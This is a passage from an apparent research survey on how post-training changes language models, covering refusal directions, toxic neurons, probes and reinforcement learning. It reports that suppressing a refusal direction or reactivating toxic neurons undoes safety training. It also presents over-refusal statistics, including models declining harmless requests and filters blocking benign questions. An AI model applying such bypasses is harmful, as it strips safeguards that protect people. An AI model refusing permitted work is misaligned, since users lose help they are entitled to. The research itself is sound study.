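| | 13 billion | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
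| Harmful requests (lower is better) | 7 billion | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| | 13 billion | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |

Pooled over both sizes, the correction reproduced 58% of the gain in math and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. It failed, for example, on a math problem in which a customer buys pastries for $204, $160 and $330. The base model added up the prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. With ΔW, it worked through the order step by step and got all three amounts right, but gave their sum as $894. The aligned model gave the correct total, $694. Lin and colleagues' method would count that difference as a single token.

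A model that refused every request would also get a perfect safety score of zero on the last test, which contains only harmful requests. The math results show that the model doesn't refuse everything, but it may still refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. If the correction makes the model refuse selectively, the vector h must already differ between harmful and ordinary requests, which means the base model had learned to tell them apart.

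Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on the LIMA examples, and its score on harmful requests got worse, from 0.66 to 0.84. LIMA's 13 examples of declining had worked fairly well for Zhou and colleagues' much larger model, but they were not enough here. So teaching a model to refuse may change it only shallowly, but it still takes suitable data.

### Where more examples keep helping

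Zhou and colleagues judged their model mainly by which answers people preferred. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tests with right answers instead. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing numbers of examples in math, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

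P ∝ D^(1/b)

Here b is a constant that depends on the model and task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. The curve can't continue forever, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, but it didn't show the early plateau that the hypothesis would suggest.

Their comparison of two versions of Llama 3 8B most weakens the original evidence. The version trained on the 1,000 LIMA examples scored 14.7% on GSM8K, while the one trained on 1,000 math problems scored 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA version's 84.4% of the time and the math version's 0.24%. Answers can evidently win a preference test because they sound like an assistant's, even when they are wrong. Zhou and colleagues relied on human judges, but in their own check GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers almost as often as crowd workers agreed with each other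 (78% against 82%).

Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 training examples, while reasoning errors kept decreasing as the training set grew, up to the largest size used.

Raghavendra and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuning can add facts, using 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended. Training on questions about the events raised the base model's accuracy on those questions from 8% to 65%, but this mostly measures memorisation. Follow-up questions are a better test because the model has to use what it learned. For example, after learning which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023, it had to name the artist's father. Accuracy on these questions rose from 12% to 37%, and from 27% to 55% for a model that had first practised answering in several steps. Later training can therefore teach a model new facts, even if models usually gain their knowledge "almost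 entirely during pretraining".

### Measuring the claim in bits

Part of this dispute is about words. Nobody had said how much a model may improve in post-training before the change stops being superficial. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the word with a quantity:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P on T, with access to θ, ≥ δ }

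T is a task (such as solving school math problems), δ is a target score, and θ is the model's parameters. C is the length in bits of the shortest program P that reaches the target score when it can use the model. Without the model, the program would have to contain everything the task requires, including an understanding of English. In these terms, the hypothesis is that a short program is enough for many difficult and useful tasks if it can use a pretrained model.

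No algorithm can find the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built several programs and measured their lengths. Some contain a compressed prompt, some contain compressed training examples and fine-tune the model on them when they run, and some contain a small set of extra parameters. Ordinary software libraries don't count towards the length. Each measured length is an upper bound, because a shorter program might exist.

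The pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. About 150 kilobytes brought it to 78.4%, and much longer programs added little. Most of these experiments used a checkpoint from before midtraining, so the instructions in Olmo's midtraining data can't explain the result.

They then compared pretrained and post-trained versions of the smaller Olmo 3. The best score they could get from the pretrained version on GSM8K was 67.6%, and reaching it took about 5 million bits. With the post-trained version, using more than 10,000 bits made hardly any difference. Post-training had already done most of the adapting, partly because its data included GSM8K's training problems. In another model, SmolLM3, post-training also raised the best achievable score, from 58.4% to 82.8%.

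This definition accommodates Raghavendra and colleagues' objection, since a higher target can require a longer program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reject the output-layer test because correcting only the last layer takes a long program and gives a poor score. That seems too harsh, because Chen and colleagues asked where in the network a change has to happen, not how much information it contains.

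The definition also has a gap, because it counts a program's length but ignores its running time. A short script could train a model for weeks on problems whose answers the script checks automatically. Even if the model discovered a new method during that training, the change would still count as superficial.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems is close to that case, because nobody shows the model a solution. Researchers dispute whether such training produces new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

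Most studies measure it with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With k = 1 this measures reliability, and with a large k it measures what is within the model's reach. In an invented test with two problems, the measures can move in opposite directions:

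| | p, problem A | p, problem B | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| After training | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder form of this pattern in math, coding and questions about images. The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but their base models caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one math benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain much of the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read a base model's correct answers to 25 GSM8K problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one answer with sound reasoning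 for 24 of them.

One possible reason is that, under this training method, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are the problems that most need new reasoning, and argues for training on a planned sequence of problems to address this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Short training mostly made the format of the answers more consistent, while longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

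Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, blame the usual order of training, in which SFT comes before reinforcement learning. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model and tested both approaches on its checkpoints. Reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K when applied directly, but raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32 when applied after SFT. The order of training can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues' math models also skipped SFT and still showed reversals. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, and some of the reversals that Yue and colleagues saw took more attempts to appear.

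Difficulty seems to matter more. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained tiny models on artificial math problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right. Reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems with 2 to 10 operations, but training on problems with 11 to 14, which the base model could occasionally solve, improved pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42%. The models also needed some prior exposure to a problem's context. When the problems were set in a different context, such as a school instead of a zoo, training failed if that context had made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, and worked if it had made up 1%.

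*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes knowing the steps of a solution from being able to combine them. The experiment uses two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Small models learned each operation separately, and some also saw examples that combined the two. All the models then went through the same reinforcement learning on combinations.

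| Model | Combined examples seen | pass@1, before and after | pass@64, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.000, 0.000 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 0.064, 0.452 | 0.180, 0.482 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 0.751, 0.988 | 0.893, 1.000 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0.000, 0.476 | 0.000, 0.500 |

Qwen could carry out both operations perfectly, but without examples that combined them, it never solved a combined problem and so never improved. With 100 such examples it succeeded occasionally, and reinforcement learning then more than doubled the share of problems it could solve. Gemma improved without combined examples, but its training log records that it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning, which gave it enough successes to learn from.

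A model can make such gains without learning any new step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by making the single steps of long solutions reliable. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.6. The whole solution succeeds about 4 times in 100,000 attempts, so even 128 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If the probability per step rises to 0.95, the solution succeeds 36% of the time. The two sides of the dispute can therefore be describing the same change, because more reliable steps make a problem solvable that the model almost never solved before.

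Models still seem to need training on combined skills to learn to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on separate math skills often scored above 69% on each but mostly failed when a problem required both, and stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but practice on separate skills may not teach a model to combine them. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%. Because that accuracy is averaged over attempts, it doesn't show whether the model solved problems it couldn't solve before or solved the same ones more reliably.

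There is less evidence that reinforcement learning invents strategies. *Select and Improve* (2026) used SFT examples to teach models to reason forwards, backwards or both ways. Reinforcement learning then taught the model with both strategies to choose the right one for each problem. The models with one strategy extended it to somewhat longer problems and then stalled. All these experiments used fairly small models and short training. Yue and colleagues expect that larger-scale training and interaction with an environment could go further.

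### The version that survives

A defensible form of the hypothesis is that pretraining supplies nearly all the information in a model's answers, along with most of the component skills. Post-training can change tone and format with very little data, and it can produce many refusals with only a shallow change to the network. It can add facts contained in its training examples. It can also teach the model to combine existing skills into solutions that the base model would practically never find, as long as the model sometimes succeeds or sees a few worked examples first.

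## What does alignment change inside the network?

A correction to the last layer is enough to reproduce Llama 2 Chat's refusals, so post-training may not need to change much of the network. That experiment doesn't show what post-training actually changed, so researchers compare the internal activations of a base model with those of its aligned version.

At each layer, a language model represents each token of the prompt as a vector of up to several thousand numbers, called the token's state. A state can depend on lower layers and earlier tokens, but never on later tokens. The model produces its answer from the last token's state in the top layer. If a prompt contains a text followed by a question about it, information from the text can reach the answer only through the tokens that follow the text.

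### Probes, patching and stitching

A linear probe tests whether a property can be read from a state. To test for truth, a researcher collects the states for many true and false statements and trains a classifier

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the state, w is a list of weights, b is a constant and p is the estimated probability that the statement is true. If the probe classifies new statements correctly, the states contain the information. The model may still not use it, because the probe learned from labelled examples and the model's later layers may do something else with the same numbers.

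The weights w define a direction in the space of states. A simpler way to get such a direction is to subtract the average state for false statements from the average for true ones. Researchers compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

Activation patching tests whether a model's internal state affects its answer. The researcher saves the state at one token position and layer during one run, then puts it in the same place during another run. If the answer changes, it depends on something in the state at that place. Copying states from a base model into its aligned version shows at which tokens and layers the differences between the two models affect the answer.

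Model stitching shows which layers' parameters account for a difference in behavior between a base model and its aligned version. Researchers combine layers from both models into a hybrid, for example by taking the first eight layers from the base model and the rest from the aligned model. If the hybrid behaves like the base model, the first eight layers account for the difference. The layers work together because the aligned model started as a copy of the base model.

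### Facts and truth stay in place

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used patching to find out whether post-training changes where Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B store facts. They paired statements that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied states from the true statement's run into the false statement's run, one at a time, and measured how far the model moved towards calling the false statement true:

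M = log[ P("TRUE") / P("FALSE") ]

Repeating this for every token and layer produces a map of the cells that matter. In both the base and the aligned models, the important cells were at the city, the country and the last token. Across seven sets of statements, the maps for base Llama and its Instruct version had correlations between 0.98 and 0.998. One of these sets came from facts in post-training data, so the result also holds for facts in that data.

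Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of a map's range to zero and sorted the rest into ten steps, which makes the maps look slightly more alike than they are. Even so, single cells differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Mistral maps matched about as well, except for one correlation of −0.08. In that case, a fine-tuned version of Mistral mostly answered "TRUE" even to false statements, and patching cannot locate a fact that the model does not use.

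States copied from the base model into the aligned model almost always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training thus seems to preserve the old representations of facts while adding new ones that the base model's later layers cannot use.

The direction that separates true from false statements hardly changed. A probe trained on base Llama's states classified the Instruct version's states with 81% to 99% accuracy, always within four percentage points of a probe trained on the Instruct version itself. Du and colleagues also used the base model's direction to shift the Instruct model's states towards "false", which changed its answer to "The city of Paris is in France" from true to false.

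Post-training also changes how confident models are, and Du and colleagues tested whether "entropy neurons" cause this. These last-layer neurons barely affect which token ranks highest, but they scale all the scores together, which makes the output distribution sharper or flatter. The team picked ten such neurons in each model and found that, in five comparisons, the base and aligned models shared eight to ten of them, with nearly identical weights. They conclude that entropy neurons do not explain the change in confidence. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, because they compared the neurons' weights but not how strongly they fire on real prompts.

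### The refusal direction changes

In 2024, researchers found that refusal also has a direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the states for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at the template tokens between the instruction and the answer, and subtracted:

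r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Adding the direction r to a model's states made it refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B would not list the benefits of yoga because it "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Suppressing r made the models stop refusing most harmful requests.

Du and colleagues also computed this direction for base models. In Llama 3.1, the base model's direction had very low cosine similarity to the aligned models' directions. They then added each direction to the aligned models' states and counted how many of 100 harmless requests the models refused.

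| Direction added | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 1.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| From the base model | 8% | 9% | 27% |
| From the aligned model | 100% | 75% | 68% |

The Llama result is open to an objection, because the team took the base model's direction from a different template token than the aligned model's. In Gemma and Qwen, they used the same token and layer for both directions, and the base model's direction still had much less effect.

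Du and colleagues also tested another version of Llama 3.1, fine-tuned on the Tülu 3 data. Its refusal direction made Meta's Instruct version refuse 98% of the harmless requests, so two separate post-training projects produced compatible directions from the same base model. Oddly, the base model's direction made the Tülu version refuse 85% of them. Du and colleagues suggest that the DPO stage of the Instruct version's training made it less likely to refuse. But the two versions were trained on different data, so DPO may not be the reason.

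The base model's direction may have more to do with harm than with refusal. Base Llama refused only 21% of harmful requests, so the difference between its average states may mostly reflect what the requests were about. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes supporting work by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the instruction and a separate one for refusal at the tokens after it. They also found that a model could represent a request as harmful without refusing it. Pretraining may therefore teach a model to recognise harmful requests, while post-training connects that recognition to refusal.

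Researchers have also questioned whether refusal has only one direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of tasks beyond the model's abilities and of questions with missing information. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6. The team calls these directions distinct, but they overlap much more than random directions, which almost always have a cosine near zero in a space with thousands of dimensions.

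Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as citing a policy or asking for more details. However, the model still refused about 30% to 50% of unsupported and incomplete requests when the safety direction was suppressed. Joad and colleagues then broke the model's internal states down into smaller features and found that many kinds of refusal share a core set, while other features are specific to one style or subject. A single direction can control how often a model refuses, but it leaves out much of what happens inside the network during a refusal.

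### Toxic neurons go quiet

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied toxicity reduction separately from other parts of safety alignment. They used DPO to train GPT-2 medium, an older model with 355 million parameters, on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. The model's toxicity score on prompts chosen to provoke insults and swearing fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

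Each layer has a block of neurons that adds to the state x as follows:

output = Σᵢ f(x·kᵢ)·vᵢ

The vector kᵢ determines when neuron i fires, f converts x·kᵢ into the neuron's activation, and vᵢ is the vector the neuron adds to the state. In GPT-2, some of the vᵢ vectors raise the probability of swear words. DPO barely changed these vectors or any other part of the network. Every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its values before DPO.

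The neurons fired less because the states that reached them had changed. Suppose a toxic neuron fires when x·k is above zero, and a rude prompt makes it 0.3. If many tiny changes in earlier layers shift x so that x·k falls by 0.4, the neuron does not fire, even though its k and v are the same. The model could still produce toxic text, and reactivating a few of the neurons brought the score back to 0.458. Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes are so small and spread out because the KL penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting point.

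*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment on four models and found that lower activation of toxic neurons explains only a small part of the drop in toxicity. In Llama 3.1 8B, DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241. When the team set only the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO activations, the score fell to 0.488, a drop 3% as large as the full reduction. The share was highest in GPT-2 medium, at 24%.

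The rest of the reduction in toxicity came from small shifts across all the neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half of them pushed the state less towards toxicity, and they outweighed the others, which pushed it more. The larger group included neurons that work against toxicity and became more active, which the earlier explanation left out. Yang and colleagues confirmed that the weights barely change, so the ability to write toxic text survives DPO. But they found that the bypass involves far more of the network than Lee and colleagues thought.

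### When answers and representations disagree

The truth direction shows that a model can represent a property the same way before and after post-training, but the model may still use that representation differently when it answers. In *Represented but misread*, the sharpest test so far, Jochen Laubrock studied six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their aligned versions. He asked the models whether German texts came from a human or an AI and scored each answer as log P("AI") − log P("human"). He also trained probes to make the same judgment from the models' internal states.

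To compare the two, he used d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of how well a judge separates two classes regardless of any bias towards one answer. Take these invented scores:

| Text | Author | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | AI | −1.0 |
| B | AI | −2.0 |
| C | Human | −1.5 |
| D | Human | −3.0 |

All the scores are negative, so the model answers "human" every time. But there are four ways to pair an AI text with a human one, and in three of them the AI text has the higher score. This share, 0.75, is called the AUC, and

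d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

where z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Here z(0.75) is 0.67, so d′ is 0.95. A model that orders half the pairs correctly has a d′ of zero. A stronger bias towards "human" would lower all the scores equally and leave d′ unchanged. If d′ is negative, the model scores human texts as more AI-like than AI texts, and bias cannot explain that.

The probes had a median d′ of 1.35 on short chat messages, 2.66 on newspaper segments and 3.70 on textbook summaries. The d′ of the models' answers was mostly near zero, and often below it. Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). A drop of that size would take a model from ordering 50% of pairs correctly to about 40%. Post-training lowered d′ in 14 of 18 comparisons with the same prompt. The average drop was similar across three wordings of the prompt, but only eight of the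 18 comparisons showed a drop with every wording.

Classifiers that only counted words did as well as the probes or better, so a good probe result does not mean that the models understand authorship in any deep way. Because the classifiers and probes had both learned from labelled examples, Laubrock put up to 16 labelled examples into the prompts too. Most models improved, but the aligned versions still did worse than their base models in all five comparisons, so a lack of examples does not explain the decline.

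Post-training also changed how the models used information in the prompt. If a prompt says that 80% of the texts are by AI instead of 20%, an ideal judge's log-odds that a text is by AI rise by ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. The base models' log-odds rose by 6% to 51% of this amount. Those of five of the six aligned models rose by 1.3 to 3.9 times this amount, although their scores had also become more extreme overall.

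Post-training had the opposite effect with negated statements. Laubrock asked whether sentences such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. The highest possible d′ in this test was 4.54.

| Model | Base model's probe | Base model's answers | Aligned model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
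| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The probes separated true from false perfectly in every base model, but four of the models gave poor answers until post-training. The Gemma results are less certain because the base versions rarely used the words "True" or "False". A further test suggests why OLMo 2 and Apertus answered poorly. Probes trained on plain statements classified negated ones backwards, as if the base models tracked whether the city and country belonged together and ignored the "not". After SFT, probes trained the same way classified the negated statements correctly.

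Post-training made little difference for most models on plain statements about various facts. OLMo 2's answers on these statements were already close to its probe's, so it had little unused information.

### Where the change happens

In OLMo 2 and Apertus, most of the change came with SFT, and later stages added little. On textbook summaries, Apertus fell from a d′ of 0.43 to −0.04 during SFT and stayed there. Stitching linked the drop to the early layers, out of 32 in total:

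| Apertus model | d′ on textbook summaries |
|---|---|
| Base | 0.43 |
| SFT | −0.04 |
| First 8 layers from base, the rest from SFT | 0.59 |
| First 8 layers from SFT, the rest from base | −0.50 |

The first quarter of the network was enough to determine whether the judgment worked. However, both hybrids fell outside the range of the two original models, so stitching has some effect of its own. The result held only partly for chat messages, where eight early layers from the SFT model were not enough to produce the decline. For negated statements, the improvement depended on layers 9 to 16.

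Patching located the change in the tokens after the text, which include the question and take information from the text. At layer 16, replacing the base model's states for the text with the SFT model's left d′ at 0.43, while replacing its states for the later tokens lowered d′ to −0.42. The reverse swap raised the SFT model's d′ from −0.04 to 0.41. By the middle of the network, then, the two models' states for the text were interchangeable.

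Laubrock then tested whether training data can control this change. He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 questions on whether news articles were written by a human or an AI. The table shows d′ for the resulting answers.

| Added questions | Unseen news articles | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
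| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| With random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| With correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |

Fine-tuning with correct labels greatly improved the model's answers on three kinds of text but made them worse on chat messages. The features that mark AI writing in news indicate human writing in chats. Laubrock checked this with a probe trained on news in the base model. The probe's scores for individual chats had a correlation of 0.68 with the fine-tuned model's answers, compared with 0.04 when the model was fine-tuned with random labels. Fine-tuning with correct labels had connected the answers to features that the base model already represented.

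The original post-training data fit this explanation. OLMo 2's SFT data contain 2,685 requests to judge whether statements are true or false, and Laubrock found none that ask who wrote a text. But the experiment does not show what caused the original decline. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce it, perhaps because he used only about 2% of the original conversations and updated the model in a more limited way.

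### How far "expression, not knowledge" holds

The claim that post-training "changes expression, not knowledge" is roughly right if knowledge means information that a probe can read from a model's states for a text. Probes trained on a base model's states almost always worked on the aligned model's states, at every depth. But "expression" suggests tone and format, and post-training also changed which answers the models gave. Apertus ordered negated statements backwards before post-training and perfectly afterward, although the probe result was the same.

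The claim fails more clearly in the lower half of the network. At layers 2 to 12 of Apertus, copying the SFT model's states for the text alone into the base model reproduced 22% to 46% of the decline in authorship judgments, but in OLMo 2 it reproduced none.

The pattern was different for negated statements. Transferring the SFT model's layer 12 states for the statement to the base OLMo 2 model produced 82% of the improvement, so the base model's own upper layers could use those states correctly. The figure was still 75% when the statement came before the question, so the states could not have depended on what the task was. SFT had changed how OLMo 2 represents negated sentences, not only how it answers questions about them.

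## When a model refuses, does it still hold the answer?

A user who gets a refusal can't tell whether the model lacks the answer or has learned not to give it, though the wording offers a hint. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, counting some twice because they can run with or without step-by-step reasoning. In 70% of refusals, the stated reason was that the request was harmful or wrong. Another 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the developer's rules, and only 1% cited a lack of ability.

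The wording of a refusal is weak evidence of whether a model still holds the answer, because post-training also shapes that wording. GPT-4o apologised in 94% of its refusals and GPT-5.3 in 4%, but that doesn't mean the newer model has less knowledge. Better evidence comes from which requests models refuse and from the probabilities they assign to the answers they withhold.

### Which requests models refuse

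Developers sort harmful requests into categories and test each one separately. In its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists scores for nonviolent crime, extremism, hate, self-harm, gore and sexual content, among others. Li and colleagues used the 14 categories of Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies unsafe text. Across all their models, refusal rates were highest for violent crimes (95%), sex-related crimes (92%) and suicide and self-harm (91%). The lowest rate, 47%, was for specialised advice, which covers medical, legal and financial questions.

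| Category | GPT-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4.20 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 100% | 100% | 92% | 92% | 85% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 100% | 93% | 79% | 100% | 79% |
| Intellectual property | 100% | 100% | 56% | 70% | 70% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 89% | 50% | 75% | 86% | 57% |
| Defamation | 83% | 92% | 17% | 83% | 42% |
| Specialised advice | 50% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 30% |
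| All 14 categories | 88% | 88% | 61% | 78% | 64% |

Developers seem to agree about violence and disagree about defamation and copyright. Any single percentage in the table is weak evidence, since most categories had only 10 to 25 prompts. The 50% for Claude Opus 4.6 on weapons is particularly doubtful. The table leaves out six of that model's 200 prompts, which a separate filter blocked before the model could answer. If several of those were about weapons, only the milder weapons prompts remained.

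The pattern is similar for models that take images as well as text. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) reports that child sexual exploitation and self-harm drew the strongest refusals in nearly all model families, ahead of weapons and violent crime.

The category of a request also affects how a model refuses it. Li and colleagues found the most sympathy and the least condemnation in refusals of requests about suicide and self-harm. About 40% of those refusals still described the request as wrong, although clinical guidance recommends a nonjudgmental attitude.

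### Refusing harmless requests

A high refusal rate on harmful prompts doesn't show that a model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, therefore measured two rates for each of 21 open-weight models, many of them older:

over-refusal = P(refusal | harmless prompt)

harmful compliance = P(unsafe answer | harmful prompt)

The figures below come from OR-Bench, a test built around harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

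| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across the 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts was almost uncorrelated with the rate of giving unsafe answers to harmful ones (−0.03). Airavata, an Indian model, refused two in five harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to more than one in ten harmful ones. Qwen did well on both measures, so a model doesn't have to refuse many harmless prompts to be safe on this test.

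Single words seem to trigger many of the mistaken refusals. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 12% of those that mentioned Latinos. When a user wrote about being proud to be Jewish, Llama 3 8B declined to give a response that "may be perceived as discriminatory". The model had probably learned that such words often appear in requests it should refuse.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses 47 sets of three prompts about protein research to separate a prompt's risk from its wording. Each set poses the same task for three targets of increasing risk. In one set, the three prompts ask for a molecule that binds to a common human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and a bacterial toxin on a US government list of dangerous agents, respectively. Rates of outright refusal ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across 19 recent models.

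The team used Youden's J to score how well each model distinguished the risk levels. J is the share of risky prompts refused minus the share of harmless prompts refused. A model that refuses 90% of risky prompts and 10% of harmless ones scores 0.8, and a model that refuses everything scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7's score was 65% below that of earlier versions, with no improvement in catching risky prompts. Half of the 18 models the team counts as frontier often answered risky prompts partly or with caveats, which a simple refusal rate can't capture.

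Even the risky prompts in Weidener and colleagues' research-oriented test are legitimate research. A high J means that refusals follow the official risk lists, not that the refusals prevent harm.

### Filters and the model behind them

Weidener and colleagues conclude that some of these refusals reflect how the model was accessed more than its weights. They found that using Anthropic's interface multiplied the odds of refusal by about 21, though with a wide margin of error, and that 99.8% of those refusals carried the same reason code.

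Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable is available to everyone and has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, including classifiers that block some harmless requests, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available to vetted users. In tests, Mythos rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a report on independent tests of the earlier Claude Fable 5, cites tests by the company Vals AI in which Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. That rate measures the product with its safeguards, and the underlying model can still hold the answer to every question the product refuses.

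Trained refusals can also depend on the user, even though the model has the same knowledge for every user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model that learned in post-training to refuse a wider range of risky requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially dangerous. The model also applies stricter limits to users under 18.

Older evaluations counted refusals, but OpenAI now reports a rate of safe completion. An answer passes if its content and the model's actions stay within policy, so the model can pass by refusing, giving general information or offering a safer alternative. OpenAI ran these tests without its separate safeguards, so the results apply to the model alone. Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and also refused fewer harmless ones.

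### Harmful text in a harmless task

Most safety tests use harmful requests. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) instead test ordinary tasks that involve harmful text supplied by the user, such as translating an extremist pamphlet.

The team collected 1,357 harmful passages in ten categories, all written by a model without safety training. They paired each passage with nine tasks that depend on it to different degrees. Translating, polishing and summarising rely almost entirely on the passage. Explaining it, extending it or writing a story from it also requires the model's own knowledge. The remaining tasks, such as writing posts on the same topic, take little from the passage beyond its subject. An OpenAI classifier judged whether each response was harmful.

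Across nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, translation produced harmful responses for an average of 51% of the passages. Qwen3 gave harmful responses in an average of 3.9 of the nine tasks per passage, while Llama 3 did so in 0.18.

These results suggest that safety training targets the request more than the content. A question about how to build a weapon resembles the prompts that models learn to refuse, while "translate this document" resembles the many prompts they learn to carry out. When Chu and colleagues told the models to check the material for safety first, harmful responses became much rarer. So the models could often recognise harmful material but didn't act on this by default, which fits the earlier finding that a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

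This behaviour is less clearly a failure than the study suggests. Chu and colleagues compare the models with professional translators, who should decline harmful work under their code of ethics. But police officers, historians and content moderators need translations of extremist texts. A faithful translation of a harmful passage also counts as harmful almost by definition, but it may give the user little they didn't already have, and it is less bad than elaborating on the passage from the model's own knowledge.

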